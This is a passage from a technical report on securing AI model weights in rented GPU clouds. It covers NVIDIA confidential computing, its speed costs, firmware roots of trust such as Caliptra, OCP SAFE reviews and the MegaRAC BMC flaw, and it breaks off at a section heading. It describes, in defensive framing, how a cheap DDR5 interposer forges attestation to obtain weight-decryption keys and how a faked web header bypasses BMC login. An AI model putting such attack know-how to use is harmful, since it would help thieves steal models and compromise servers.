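NVIDIA introduced GPU confidential computing with the H100 in 2023 and has extended it since. A lab renting a server still has to check what it supports, because server models differ in how many GPUs one protected unit can contain and how the links between those GPUs are handled.

| System | Largest protected unit | Links between GPUs | Host processor |
|---|---|---|---|
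| Hopper servers (H100, H200) | One GPU, or eight GPUs in one virtual machine | Unencrypted in the eight-GPU mode | Intel or AMD |
| Blackwell servers (B200) | Eight GPUs in one virtual machine | Encrypted | Intel or AMD |
| Grace Blackwell racks (GB200, GB300) | Probably none | Not applicable without the mode | NVIDIA Grace |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | The whole rack of 72 GPUs, according to NVIDIA | Encrypted | NVIDIA Vera |

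On Hopper, a model too large for one GPU needs a confidential computing mode called Protected PCIe. According to NVIDIA, this mode puts eight GPUs and four switches in one confidential virtual machine and leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted to improve performance. The weights stay in each GPU's memory once the model has loaded, but the GPUs exchange intermediate results over the unencrypted links. A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that a physical attacker could compromise that data, but adds that equipment for decoding NVLink may be difficult to obtain. That difficulty gives some protection against a thief with a small budget, but very little against a state.

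Blackwell GPUs have dedicated circuits for encrypting NVLink, but buyers had to wait for software before they could use that protection. In the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a customer who could not get eight GPUs working together learned that support would come in a later release. Another reply then confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with NVIDIA's 590 series of drivers.

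Sources conflict on whether NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell racks support confidential computing, but they probably do not. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that the mode needs an Intel processor with TDX or an AMD processor with SEV. These racks use NVIDIA's own Grace processors, which have neither. Supermicro, a server maker, advertises the GB300 NVL72, a Grace Blackwell rack, with confidential computing on its *Secure AI* sales page. NVIDIA's technical paper deserves more weight than a sales page, although it dates from August 2025 and NVIDIA could have added support since. VentureBeat also describes Vera Rubin NVL72 as the first platform to offer the protection across a whole rack, which implies that the previous rack did not.

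This gap is serious because clouds are still installing Grace Blackwell racks, as Nscale is doing for Microsoft in Portugal. It may also help explain why AWS never listed the encrypted route to the GB200 that it announced in 2024.

For Rubin, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises protection across a whole rack at near-normal performance. VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every connection between its 72 GPUs and 36 processors. A very large model could run inside one protected unit. So far these are NVIDIA's claims about a new product, and the independent studies cover the H100 and B200, not Rubin.

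Rubin also changes whom the lab has to trust. On a B200 server, Intel or AMD vouches for the processor and NVIDIA for the GPUs. NVIDIA makes both the processors and the GPUs in a Vera Rubin rack, so a flaw in its design process or a theft of its signing keys could undermine the evidence for both.

### The cost in speed

Jain and colleagues wrote that most inference still runs without this protection because the protection slows it down. That reason has become much weaker on Blackwell. In June 2026, Amean Asad and Ansgar Grunseid of the company Confidential.ai published *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, for which they ran the same models on the same B200 server with the mode on and off.

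| Work | Model | Requests at once | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU, standard serving software | Qwen3-8B | 16 to 64 | 34–39% |
| One GPU, patched software | Qwen2.5-72B | 1 to 32 | Under 1% |
| Four GPUs, long answers (2,048 tokens) | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion weights | 32 | 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, long answers (2,048 tokens) | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 | About 3% |
| Eight GPUs, short answers (256 tokens) | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 | 14% |
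| Eight GPUs, training at 16-bit precision | Two in-house models, 41 and about 43 billion weights | Not applicable | 11–13% |

The arithmetic on the GPU hardly slows down at all. Most of the loss comes from communication, starting with the commands that the processor sends to the GPU. Each one takes about 12 microseconds longer with the mode on. If the software sends $n$ commands to produce the next token for every request in a batch, the extra time per step is roughly

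$$n \times 12\ \mu\text{s}.$$

For Qwen3.5-9B handling eight requests at once, Asad and Grunseid put $n$ at about 185, which predicts a delay of 2.2 milliseconds. They measured a delay of 2.3 milliseconds on a step that normally takes 4.5. Software can avoid most of this delay by bundling the commands into a few large groups.

Confidential computing also slows standard serving software by making the GPU wait while the software copies finished tokens back to the CPU. Normally the GPU starts on the next tokens during the copy. A patch that moves the copying to a separate worker restores this overlap. As of June 2026, the main serving programs did not yet include the patch, so a lab that switches on confidential computing without it might lose a third of its output and conclude that the mode is impractical.

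Encrypting traffic between GPUs took 10 to 18% of the bandwidth, a loss that software can't remove. How much this matters depends on how often the GPUs exchange data. They exchange the most while reading a prompt, so encryption slows a service that gives short answers more than one that gives long answers. Splitting the model over four GPUs instead of eight halved the slowdown and kept 94% of the speed. Training slows down more because the GPUs exchange data constantly, and at 8-bit precision each training step took 24% longer.

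These figures come from a company with an apparent interest in low ones, but Asad and Grunseid report bad results as well as good ones and give the configuration for each. They also say they tested speed, not security. For a model that fits in one server, the slowdown now looks acceptable to a lab that wants to protect its weights.

The performance loss is harder to judge for models that run across several servers. With confidential computing on, network cards can no longer use GPUDirect RDMA to write directly into GPU memory, so data has to go through the CPU and the slow encrypted buffer at both ends. Large services often process prompts on one group of servers and generate answers on another, relying on fast transfers between the two. Asad and Grunseid did not measure this arrangement, and its performance loss could be far more than 3%.

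NVIDIA, Intel and AMD are working on a standard called TDISP that would bring the GPU directly into the protected environment and remove the buffer. The GPU, the processor and any switch between them must all support it. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's 590 driver still used the buffer on both Hopper and Blackwell, and Linux gained only initial TDISP support in early 2026.

### An attack with equipment costing under $1,000

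Processors encrypt a confidential virtual machine's memory partly to stop someone at the server from reading data off the wires between the processor and its memory modules. In October 2025, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, mainly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, showed that this encryption is weaker than it looks. The researchers built a device that records traffic to DDR5 memory, the type in current servers. They spent less than $1,000, using second-hand parts and simple soldering tools, while earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. According to The Hacker News (2025), two other attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, were published only weeks earlier and worked on the older DDR4 memory.

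All three attacks exploit the same design choice, deterministic encryption, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*. The processor turns the same data into the same encrypted pattern every time. An eavesdropper cannot read the data but can recognise repeats, and enough repeats can expose a secret key. An earlier Intel design for desktop machines avoided this problem but protected only 512 MB of memory. Intel gave up that stronger encryption so that servers could protect up to a terabyte.

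Chuang and colleagues recovered the key that a fully updated Intel server uses to prove it is genuine, which let them sign false evidence for any computer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts the time needed at about 15 minutes. It also describes a forged report full of nonsensical measurements that still passed at Intel's highest level of trust. The researchers also took signing keys from software running inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's newest servers.

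The attack defeated the check that depends on NVIDIA's GPU without breaking the GPU itself. The attackers presented a genuine GPU report from one computer as if it came from another, alongside forged evidence for the processor. The combination passed the check even though the work ran without any protection. In the worked example, the lab's key service would accept the evidence and give the key to a machine whose owner can read everything.

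Intel and AMD both consider such attacks out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation. Intel told the researchers that an update cannot change the encryption in existing processors, so Chuang and colleagues expect the attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future. The researchers advise users to make sure they trust their cloud, even though vendors sell confidential computing as a replacement for that trust.

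### Who could do this in a leased hall?

On RAND's scale, $1,000 is the budget of an SL1 attacker, a lone amateur. Getting the equipment next to the right server is much harder, but an attacker may be able to avoid it. A thief could buy an Intel server, extract its key at home and use that key to pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one. If the lab's key service accepts any genuine Intel processor, a dishonest administrator at the cloud could then start the lab's virtual machine on the unprotected machine and receive the lab's key without anyone touching the lab's real servers.

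Chuang and colleagues suggest that the lab keep a list of individual processors it knows are in a secure building, and refuse all others. A forger then has to extract the key from a listed server, so locks, guards and cameras matter again. This seems quite practical for a lab that rents whole halls for months, since the same servers stay in place. It would be harder for a customer who rents a few machines by the hour.

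The landlord's technicians, the neocloud's repair staff and the server manufacturer's engineers may all be able to open a listed server in a leased hall, and servers also leave the hall for repair. But the published attack needed control of the host's operating system as well as the recording device. The landlord's technicians normally have no login and remote administrators have no access to the building, so the neocloud's own hardware staff are the most likely to have both. Giving logins and physical access to different people would therefore help a good deal, as would removing a server from the list after any unexplained outage until someone has inspected it.

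Nitro may resist this kind of attack better. AWS says nobody can log in to a Nitro host, which would make it much harder for a technician with a recording device to control what the processor does. The evidence for a Nitro instance also comes from AWS's own system, so a key stolen from an Intel processor would not be enough to forge it. AWS also runs the security of its data-centre floors, whereas a neocloud may share that job with a landlord.

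The case for Nitro is only an inference, though. NCC Group left the physical environment out of its review, and the proofs for the Isolation Engine assume that the hardware behaves correctly. Nitro relies on AWS's staff having no way to access the data, but that design doesn't cover someone who solders a new connection onto the board. The lab would then depend on whatever memory encryption the processor provides.

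The physical attacks so far have all targeted the CPU's memory, while the weights in use sit in the GPU's memory, inside the same package as the GPU chip. Gu and colleagues think probing them there would be difficult and would likely destroy the GPU. NVIDIA also excludes this kind of attack from its threat model, even though data in the GPU's memory is unencrypted during computation. The SL5 draft therefore asks for tamper protection in the chip.

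### Measured against SL4

RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was a strategic next step for protecting weights. elsiejang1, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, an essay from around the start of 2026, lists the three conditions that RAND attached to it at SL4:

1. The protected environment must resist physical attack.
2. The key that encrypts the weights must originate inside that environment and never leave it.
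3. The environment must run only audited, signed code that can output the model's answers and nothing else.

The mode does not meet the first condition, according to its makers. The key-release design also departs from the second, because the lab keeps a copy of the key in its own service. This is reasonable for a lab that has to start the model on thousands of servers, but it gives a thief another place to steal the key from.

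The third condition depends on the lab. Attestation proves that a particular image started, and it succeeds even if that image includes a tool for exporting files. Thiergart and colleagues add that current hardware cannot stop an intruder from combining several permitted operations to extract data. A lab could come close to meeting this condition by keeping the image very small and strictly reviewing every change. Few clouds could do that work for a lab, and a lab that let them would be trusting the operator again.

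### Checking the evidence in practice

A survey by the research firm IDC and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, found that 18% of organisations used confidential computing in production and 57% were running pilots. According to VentureBeat, 84% of respondents had trouble validating attestation.

The blog Unmitigated Risk traces the problem to the TPM, the security chip that computer makers have fitted to millions of machines since the 2000s. Using the fingerprints that a TPM signs requires knowing the correct ones, and the industry never built a reliable way to publish those and keep them current. The blog finds that few vendors publish them even now. Without them, a customer receives genuine evidence but has nothing to compare it with.

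This criticism applies less to a lab's weights than to most other uses. The lab builds its own virtual machine, so it knows the machine's fingerprint, and NVIDIA publishes the values for its GPU firmware and drivers. The mode also treats most of the host's firmware as untrusted, so the lab can protect the weights without fingerprints for the BMC or the network card. It still needs those fingerprints to detect an altered DPU, for instance, but such a DPU should no longer be able to read the weights.

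Keeping the rules current is likely to cause more trouble. When NVIDIA or Intel releases new firmware, the key service has to accept the new values before the operator installs it, or servers will fail to get their keys when they restart. When a flaw becomes known, the service has to stop accepting the old values, even if half the fleet still runs the old firmware. An engineer facing an outage will be tempted to relax the check, and it may stay relaxed for months. A lab that buys this protection in effect takes on a new service that it must keep running at all times without loosening the checks.

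Apple has shown at scale that a company can design its own hardware and still give outsiders evidence they can verify. Its Private Cloud Compute service runs AI requests from Apple devices on servers Apple designs. Apple publishes every production build in a public log, and users' devices won't send requests to a server whose evidence doesn't match the log. Apple also gives researchers a copy of the environment to examine. AWS and Google could give customers something similar if they chose to.

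### Trainium and TPUs

Google's and AWS's main AI chips do not appear to match NVIDIA's confidential computing mode. According to elsiejang1, a Google representative confirmed at an October 2025 workshop that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing on the chip. The latest version, TPUv7, has a root of trust and checks its firmware at start-up, and Google also offers confidential virtual machines on the host processor. AWS can attest the software on an instance before the customer decrypts the weights, but elsiejang1 found no public documents suggesting that Trainium or Inferentia encrypts its memory as NVIDIA's mode does. elsiejang1's essay is a single source and most of a year old, though it agrees with AWS's own June 2026 list of confidential computing features.

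Google DeepMind evidently sees value in confidential computing on TPUs, since the first version of its safety framework, from May 2024, included it in the highest security level. The workshop representative suggested that more customer demand might put the feature on Google's roadmap. NVIDIA started its own research because one customer asked.

A lab can partly make up for the missing feature by running a protected environment on the host processor and connecting it to the AI chip. Anthropic and Pattern Labs describe this fallback in their paper on confidential inference, and concede that it isn't fully secure and may leak through side channels. Anthropic has a direct interest because it runs its models on Trainium, TPUs and NVIDIA GPUs. With Trainium and TPUs, it depends more on AWS's and Google's promises about their staff than it would if it used a B200 with confidential computing switched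 on.

Purchased hardware therefore protects better against the operator's staff than hyperscalers' own chips do, at least against software attacks and where the customer can check the evidence. However, NVIDIA makes that hardware, and any cloud can buy it, including the hyperscalers. In May 2025, Google announced Kubernetes servers with H100s in confidential mode. elsiejang1 believes that AWS's customers can combine NVIDIA's mode with Nitro, but AWS's feature list doesn't mention it, and a lab should ask for a working demonstration before relying on it. CoreWeave depends on purchased parts far more than Google or AWS, but in mid-November 2026 it still listed the same protection as a planned feature.

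## Can outsiders vouch for firmware and roots of trust?

With GPU confidential computing, a lab doesn't have to trust most of the host's firmware, but it still has to trust the firmware inside the processor and the GPU. Many servers also run without confidential computing. A hyperscaler can read and sign much of its own firmware, but a neocloud has to get similar assurance from outsiders. Two industry projects offer some of it. Caliptra produces evidence of which firmware a chip has started, and OCP SAFE has independent firms review that firmware's security.

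### How Caliptra vouches for a chip

Caliptra is a small block of circuitry and code that a chip maker copies into a larger chip, such as a processor, a GPU or a drive controller. Its specification, from CHIPS Alliance (2025), an open-source hardware group, puts its size at about a quarter of a square millimetre. It works in this order:

1. At the factory, the chip receives a random secret, stored in one-time fuses in a scrambled form that only Caliptra's circuits can undo. Caliptra derives an identity key from the secret, and the chip maker signs a certificate for it.
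2. When the power comes on, Caliptra is among the first parts to start. It recovers the secret, rebuilds the identity key and wipes the unscrambled secret.
3. It checks the signature on its own firmware and takes a fingerprint of it before letting it run.
4. The rest of the chip's firmware starts piece by piece. Each piece sends Caliptra a fingerprint of the next one before running it.
5. When someone asks, Caliptra signs the collected fingerprints and returns them with its chain of certificates.

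The signing key depends on the firmware as well as on the chip. Caliptra starts from a secret value $c_0$ tied to the chip's identity and computes

$$c_1 = \mathrm{mix}(c_0,\, s,\, h(F_1)), \qquad c_2 = \mathrm{mix}(c_1,\, h(F_2)).$$

Here $F_1$ is the first piece of Caliptra's firmware that can change, $F_2$ is its main firmware, $h$ computes a fingerprint, and mix is a one-way function. Changing a single bit of $F_1$ changes $c_1$ and every key derived from it, so altered firmware cannot sign with the original's keys.

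The value $s$ records the chip's security state, including whether debugging is on. Some chips' debug functions let an operator read a tenant's unencrypted data. With Caliptra, if an operator started a chip with debugging on, the signed evidence would show it.

Caliptra has important limits. It signs the fingerprints the rest of the chip sends, so the chip maker's own start-up code, which may be closed, has to send accurate ones. Somebody then has to compare them with the correct values. The fingerprints describe what started, so they may not reveal a later break-in to the running firmware. If the genuine firmware has a flaw, Caliptra will still confirm that the chip is running it. CHIPS Alliance also treats attacks that open up the chip as out of scope and leaves physical countermeasures to each chip maker.

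### A second signature for the owner

The owner's signature may be the most useful part of Caliptra's design for a cloud that buys its chips. Both the chip's vendor and its owner sign Caliptra's firmware. If the chip has fuses for the owner's key and the owner has set them, Caliptra rejects firmware that the owner has not signed. A thief with the vendor's signing key would then also need the owner's key to load malicious firmware.

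Without those fuses, Caliptra takes the owner's public key from the firmware image and reports it in the signed evidence. The cloud has to check that evidence to notice someone else's key.

The owner can also guard against someone who copied the chip's factory secret before delivery. When the chip arrives, the owner writes random data into a second set of fuses, and the chip derives a new identity that the thief cannot reproduce. But the thief could impersonate the chip while the owner registers the new identity, so CHIPS Alliance tells owners not to rely on the factory identity alone at that stage. The number of fuses is limited, so a cloud that buys second-hand servers may find that previous owners have used them all.

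Caliptra 1.0 mainly supplied identity, fingerprints and attestation. Version 2.0, from 2025, added an optional larger subsystem that can also control firmware updates and recovery for the whole chip. It also added ML-DSA, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers, according to the CHIPS Alliance project slides *Caliptra*. A server bought now could still be in use when quantum computers can forge today's signatures, and keys fixed in hardware are hard to replace. Caliptra's certificates carry both a conventional and a post-quantum signature.

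Bryankel (2025), in *Caliptra 2.1*, a post on Microsoft's Azure blog, describes the next version. It includes:

- Transfer of ownership, to support code that the current owner has endorsed. This could help clouds that lease or resell machines.
- ML-KEM, a post-quantum method for exchanging keys. It addresses the risk that a spy records encrypted traffic now and decrypts it years later, by which time an old model's weights may be worth much less.
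- L.O.C.K., a way of managing keys inside self-encrypting drives, with signed evidence that a drive has erased its data.
- Streaming boot, in which another component on the board sends the chip its firmware at start-up. The chip can then recover even if its own stored copy is damaged.

L.O.C.K. probably offers the most direct benefit for weights, because it could show a lab that a drive holding its model was wiped before another tenant received it.

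### Which chips contain it

Far more has been announced about Caliptra than has appeared in named products. Caliptra launched in 2022, and SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* later reported that Google and Microsoft aimed to put it in their own chips in 2024, with AMD soon after. SemiAnalysis also expected Google and Microsoft to require it in chips they bought. CHIPS Alliance calls Caliptra a "committed intercept", meaning a firm plan to build it into future designs, for Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and AMD's server chips. Bryankel claims "broad adoption" but names no product.

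Menting (2025) wrote in a December analysis for ABI Research, *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks*, that no vendor had yet announced an individual product line with Caliptra. She also wrote that NVIDIA, although a founder of the project, offers its own proprietary root of trust for each chip family in its GPUs and DPUs.

The clearest claims about products concern the chips that control servers. Axiado, which makes such chips, offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option in its Trusted Control Unit, which may be an exception to Menting's statement. It has also demonstrated the combination with two generations of AMD server processors. The *AST2700 Enablement Guide*, for developers who work with the open-source BMC software OpenBMC, describes ASPEED's AST2700 as a BMC chip with a Caliptra root of trust. QEMU, an open-source emulator, has start-up code for the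 AST2700 that handles Caliptra's data structures. Neither the guide nor the code is an ASPEED product document. A server with the chip also may not give its owner access to every Caliptra function.

| Part of a GPU server | Public evidence that it contains Caliptra | What a buyer can do now |
|---|---|---|
| AMD server processor | A commitment for server chips, with no model named | Ask which model contains it; use AMD's existing attestation meanwhile |
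| NVIDIA GPU | None; NVIDIA has its own root of trust | Check NVIDIA's signed evidence |
| NVIDIA network card or DPU | None; NVIDIA has its own root of trust | Check NVIDIA's signed evidence |
| BMC | An option from Axiado; developer documents for the AST2700 | Ask the server maker for the exact chip and its settings |
| Drive | Microsoft calls SK hynix a key adopter | Ask for the drive model and Caliptra version |

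Version 2.1 came out in October 2025. Chips take years to design and manufacture, so not many of the servers in use a year later are likely to have its new functions.

### Evidence a neocloud can use today

A neocloud can check its NVIDIA parts without waiting for Caliptra. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the entries a network card supplies, including its firmware version, security version number and fingerprints of its firmware settings. NVIDIA also shares reference values in a standard file format called CoRIM, so software can compare the card's entries against them. Converge Digest reports that BlueField-4 has a hardware root of trust and supports attestation through the same SPDM standard as earlier cards.

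A neocloud can use these checks to find cards in its fleet that have old or altered firmware, and it can pass the signed evidence to its customers.

Operators and tenants have a harder time giving a device their own identity certificate so that they don't have to rely only on the vendor's. According to CHIPS Alliance (2026), the SPDM standard lacked common commands for this, so each cloud had to build a separate integration for every vendor. Engineers from Google and AMD have written a common method, which they expect to enter version 1.5 of the standard. For now, it uses messages that SPDM leaves for vendors to define.

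BMC evidence is also crude, because the firmware ships as one large signed image and current attestation gives a single fingerprint for all of it. If a server maker updates one component, the fingerprint changes, but an outsider cannot tell from it which component was updated. A proposal presented at the Open Compute Project's October 2026 summit would take a separate fingerprint of each package and record it in a public log, so a customer could confirm that the BMC on its server contains a particular fix.

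### What an OCP SAFE review examines

Hyperscalers already had outsiders review suppliers' firmware before OCP SAFE existed. A former security chief for Microsoft's cloud, writing for the security firm IOActive (2023), recalls that Azure could buy a device only after its firmware had received a "clean" security report. Microsoft's own staff and trusted outside firms did the assessments. Bryankel (2023), in *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework*, explains that each data-centre company tended to keep such results to itself, so other buyers of the same parts did not benefit from the reviews.

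Microsoft and Google set up SAFE with the Open Compute Project in 2023 so that these reviews could be shared. The first approved reviewers were Atredis Partners, IOActive and NCC Group, and Keysight has since joined them.

Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025), in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, describe how NCC Group carries out a review. The device vendor hands over internal design documents and circuit diagrams, and makes its engineers available. The reviewers first work out who might attack the device and how. They then examine it at up to three depths:

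- Scope 1 looks for flaws that could compromise a component. It can include reading the source code that handles commands and communications.
- Scope 2 examines how the components interact and what each one assumes about the others. On one device, the reviewers found an unclear boundary between the main system and a newly built protected environment that would have let one attack the other.
- Scope 3 covers physical attacks, with hands-on tests where needed. In one recent case, the reviewers tried to disrupt a chip electrically or by similar means so that it would skip its firmware checks, and showed in a short time that this was plausible.

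The vendor receives a detailed confidential report, fixes what it chooses and can ask for a retest. It then decides whether the reviewers publish a short report, which they sign digitally. Reviewers can refuse to issue one if the vendor has withheld too much.

A SAFE review has no pass mark. To claim SAFE's endorsement for a product and firmware version, the vendor must publish the short report, but that report may list unresolved problems, so buyers have to read it. The vendor also chooses the reviewer from an approved list, which could tempt reviewers to be lenient. The Open Compute Project acknowledges that a conflict of interest would make the reports less valuable, and it sets requirements for the firms it approves.

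OCP SOLID, a separate set of requirements, partly makes up for the missing pass mark. Version 1.0 came out in January 2026, according to *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, a Semiconductor Engineering article that also promotes Keysight's review service. The requirements include post-quantum firmware signatures, protection against rollback to older firmware, and fingerprints from a root of trust, preferably Caliptra for servers. Reviewers can now check a device against these requirements, though they may still accept an unmet requirement if they explain why the device remains secure.

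### How much of a GPU server has had a review?

At least five products had a publicised SAFE review by August 2025. Bryankel names Caliptra, SK hynix's PE9010 drive and AMD's MI300X GPU, for which AMD was trying out the short report. The server firmware company AMI (2025) lists its Aptio Community Edition, which covers a server's start-up code, and its MegaRAC Community Edition, which covers the BMC.

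This coverage of some important parts is useful, but it leaves a large gap for most neoclouds because none of the five is an NVIDIA GPU, a BlueField DPU or a complete NVIDIA server. More reviews may have appeared since, and readers can check the Open Compute Project's public repository for a particular part. A vendor cannot claim SAFE's endorsement for a firmware version that has no report there.

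The short reports could work well alongside attestation. Caliptra, or a vendor's own root of trust, reports the fingerprint of the firmware on the server, and the buyer checks whether a short report covers that firmware. The buyer would learn much more from both together than from either alone. Intel planned to demonstrate this combination in October 2023.

When a firmware update fixes a serious flaw, the review of the old version does not cover the new one. Reviewers can save time by examining only the changes, but a cloud will often have to choose between reviewed firmware with a known flaw and fixed firmware that has not been reviewed. It should normally install the fix and get the review afterwards. A key service that released weights only to servers with reviewed firmware would give the cloud a reason to keep the flawed version.

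### The MegaRAC flaw of 2025

*A Historic First*, by the firmware security company Eclypsium, describes a flaw that is a good test of these checks. Eclypsium found it in MegaRAC SPx, BMC software that AMI supplies to server makers. The BMC trusted certain requests if they appeared to come from its own server. An attacker could fake this by putting a suitable value in a web request's header, and so gain full administrative access without a password. They could then alter the BMC's firmware or the server's start-up code, or use the BMC to attack other BMCs on the management network.

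Caliptra would not have prevented the break-in, because the vulnerable software came from AMI and would have had a valid signature and the expected fingerprint. Attestation could still have helped afterwards by identifying the servers that still lacked the fix. If an intruder had altered the stored firmware, a root of trust could also have detected the change at the next start.

A SAFE review had a better chance of finding the flaw beforehand, since Scope 1 covers the handling of commands and outside connections. Reviewers also had a strong hint, because in 2023 Eclypsium had reported another MegaRAC flaw that let attackers skip the login by faking a web header. However, AMI's publicised SAFE review was of the Community Edition, and the announcement does not mention SPx. A buyer who saw only that MegaRAC had passed through SAFE could easily have assumed, wrongly, that SPx had been reviewed.

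Eclypsium disclosed the flaw on 11 March 2025, according to Censys' *July 2 Advisory* (2025). On 25 June, 106 days later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA made it the first BMC flaw on its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. CISA gave federal agencies until 16 July, 127 days after disclosure, to deal with it, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*. GIXtools' *AMI MegaRAC authentication bypass flaw is being exploitated, CISA warns* reports that in late June companies were still waiting for complete patches from their vendors.

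The dates don't establish when any particular cloud installed the fix, but they do show why the wait can be long. For bought BMC firmware, the total time from disclosure to an installed patch is roughly

$$T = t_{\text{supplier}} + t_{\text{server maker}} + t_{\text{cloud}}.$$

The firmware supplier writes the fix, the server maker adapts it to each board, and the cloud tests and installs it. A cloud that writes its own BMC firmware doesn't have to wait for the server maker, and sometimes doesn't have to wait for the supplier either. A well-run neocloud can speed up only its own testing and installation, but it can also keep attackers away from the BMC by isolating the management network.

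### Altered firmware and forged updates

Caliptra is better suited to a different attack, CloudBorne, which Eclypsium demonstrated in 2019. A customer who rented a bare-metal server could plant malicious BMC firmware that remained for later customers. A root of trust that checks the BMC's firmware at every start should either block such an implant or change the signed fingerprint, in which case the next customer could refuse to load its weights. A source-code review would not reveal the implant.

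Supermicro advertises signed firmware and protection against a return to older versions on its recent servers, but some attacks would exploit the code that checks updates. If an attacker wrote an update file that tricked the BMC into checking the signature on one part of the file while installing another, the BMC would accept the attacker's firmware as genuine. Careful reviewers of the source code should look for this mistake. A separate root of trust could also detect the attacker's firmware, because it would take its own fingerprint of what had been installed.

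That second defence works only if the root of trust is separate from the BMC. If the root of trust accepts fingerprints from BMC code that the attacker has replaced, it will sign a false report. Buyers should therefore ask which component checks the BMC first, and whether the BMC can change that component.

### A buyer beside a hyperscaler

The hyperscaler in this comparison is AWS with its Nitro Cards, the case where a cloud controls the most. AWS, like the GPU clouds, is still NVIDIA's customer for the firmware inside NVIDIA GPUs.

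| | AWS, for its Nitro Cards | A neocloud, for bought parts |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Its engineers write it | Sees it only if it is open or the supplier agrees |
| Signing keys | Holds them | The supplier holds them; with Caliptra, the owner can add a second signature |
| Unwanted functions | Can leave them out | Can switch off those that the supplier makes optional |
| Time to patch | Can start work at once and update running servers | Waits for suppliers, then tests and installs |

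Access to source code is the easiest of these to get. A large neocloud can make it a condition of purchase, or pay an approved firm to read the code under a confidentiality agreement. Smaller neoclouds have less influence over vendors, and they gain the most from published SAFE reports.

Signing keys are a harder problem. If new firmware also needs the server owner's signature, a neocloud can reject a bad update or one signed with a stolen supplier key. But it can't write a fix, so if the supplier is slow, it must either run flawed firmware or switch the server off. AWS can sign a repair itself, but a thief or dishonest insider then has only one company's signing process to defeat.

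AWS's clearest remaining advantage is its ability to remove functions. CHIPS Alliance wants chip makers to adopt Caliptra's reference code without modification, which makes sense for a shared root of trust but means the buyer cannot trim it. A neocloud has more freedom with OpenBMC, which it could build without the functions it does not need if its server maker allows this. It would then have to maintain that software, much as a hyperscaler does.

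### Do open designs get more scrutiny?

Supporters of Caliptra argue that hyperscalers' secrecy is a weakness. Anyone can read Caliptra's hardware design, firmware, tests and test results, but customers cannot examine a Nitro Card this way. Bryankel adds that independent firms have formally verified parts of each Caliptra release.

There is good evidence that this scrutiny has found problems early enough to be useful. Microsoft hired NCC Group to examine Caliptra 0.9 in August and September 2023, before the 1.0 release. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) summarises the work, and the full 71-page version includes findings in ROM, the code built permanently into the chip, where a flaw found after manufacture can be very hard to repair. NCC Group's Nitro review that year excluded the cards and their firmware, so outsiders know much more about what reviewers found in Caliptra.

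But outsiders can review only the parts that are open. A chip maker still has to connect Caliptra to its own chip, and mistakes in that connection may stay hidden. Open code can also split into versions that few people check. Eclypsium counted more than 900 forks (separate copies that others can modify) of OpenBMC in early 2025, with contributions from 72 companies. AMI, which has an interest in the argument because it sells a maintained version, says such fragmentation can make it impossible for a community to verify the many copies. The problem is real, because even a thorough review of OpenBMC may not cover the version on a given server.

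Caliptra's founders tried to avoid this by prohibiting proprietary forks of its firmware. They also kept control through its technical committee, which consists of AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA and settles major issues by a three-quarters vote. Neoclouds may attend meetings and contribute code but have no vote on the committee.

Private code does not necessarily get less attention than open code. AWS employs specialists who can study Nitro full time, and it has formally verified part of the code that isolates virtual machines. Outsiders cannot compare how carefully AWS reviews Nitro with how carefully others review open code. But secrecy may not make firmware safer. Outside researchers kept finding serious flaws in MegaRAC SPx even though AMI had not made its code open.

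Outsiders can give strong evidence about Caliptra's design and useful evidence about a few other parts. They cannot yet do the same for an entire typical neocloud server. A neocloud may be able to offer more evidence than AWS about individual chips, but AWS probably has more control over how quickly faults in its own hardware are eliminated.

### Evidence that would decide it

A neocloud could start by publishing a complete firmware list for one GPU server it rents out. The list would include every chip that runs firmware, with the exact version, who holds the signing key, and whether SAFE reviewers have examined that version. For Caliptra, it should also include the version and whether the cloud has set its own owner key. A customer could then request signed fingerprints from a random sample of servers and check whether they match the list. AWS could do the same for a Nitro server, with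 a fingerprint for each card.

The reviews also need testing. Vendors could give approved reviewers firmware with serious flaws that the vendors have found but not yet disclosed. If reviewers working under normal time limits missed most of the flaws, a short review that reports no serious problems would deserve little weight. If they found nearly all of them, buyers could rely on published reviews much more than they can now.

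Patch times would be the most revealing comparison. The fairest measure runs from the day the firmware's supplier learns of a flaw to the day 99% of a cloud's affected servers can prove by attestation that they run the fix. Measuring from the public announcement would be less fair, because a company that finds a fault in its own hardware may fix it before announcing it. A year of such records for BMCs and network cards at AWS and several neoclouds would show how much the extra suppliers delay fixes. If the neoclouds finished within a few days of AWS, their dependence on suppliers would be tolerable. A gap of three months on a flaw like the one in MegaRAC would give an attacker plenty of time to copy a model.

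## Do GPU clouds run what they buy securely, and what do AI labs demand of them?

A cloud can buy a good network card and leave it in the wrong mode, or receive a firmware fix and not install it for months. Some people who test GPU clouds think these everyday mistakes matter more than who designed the chips. The main evidence comes from the analyst firm SemiAnalysis, whose testers found the open DPU link described earlier and many other faults. Frontier labs avoid many of these faults by renting whole clusters, but this does not protect the labs from the company that runs the cluster.

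### How SemiAnalysis tested the clouds

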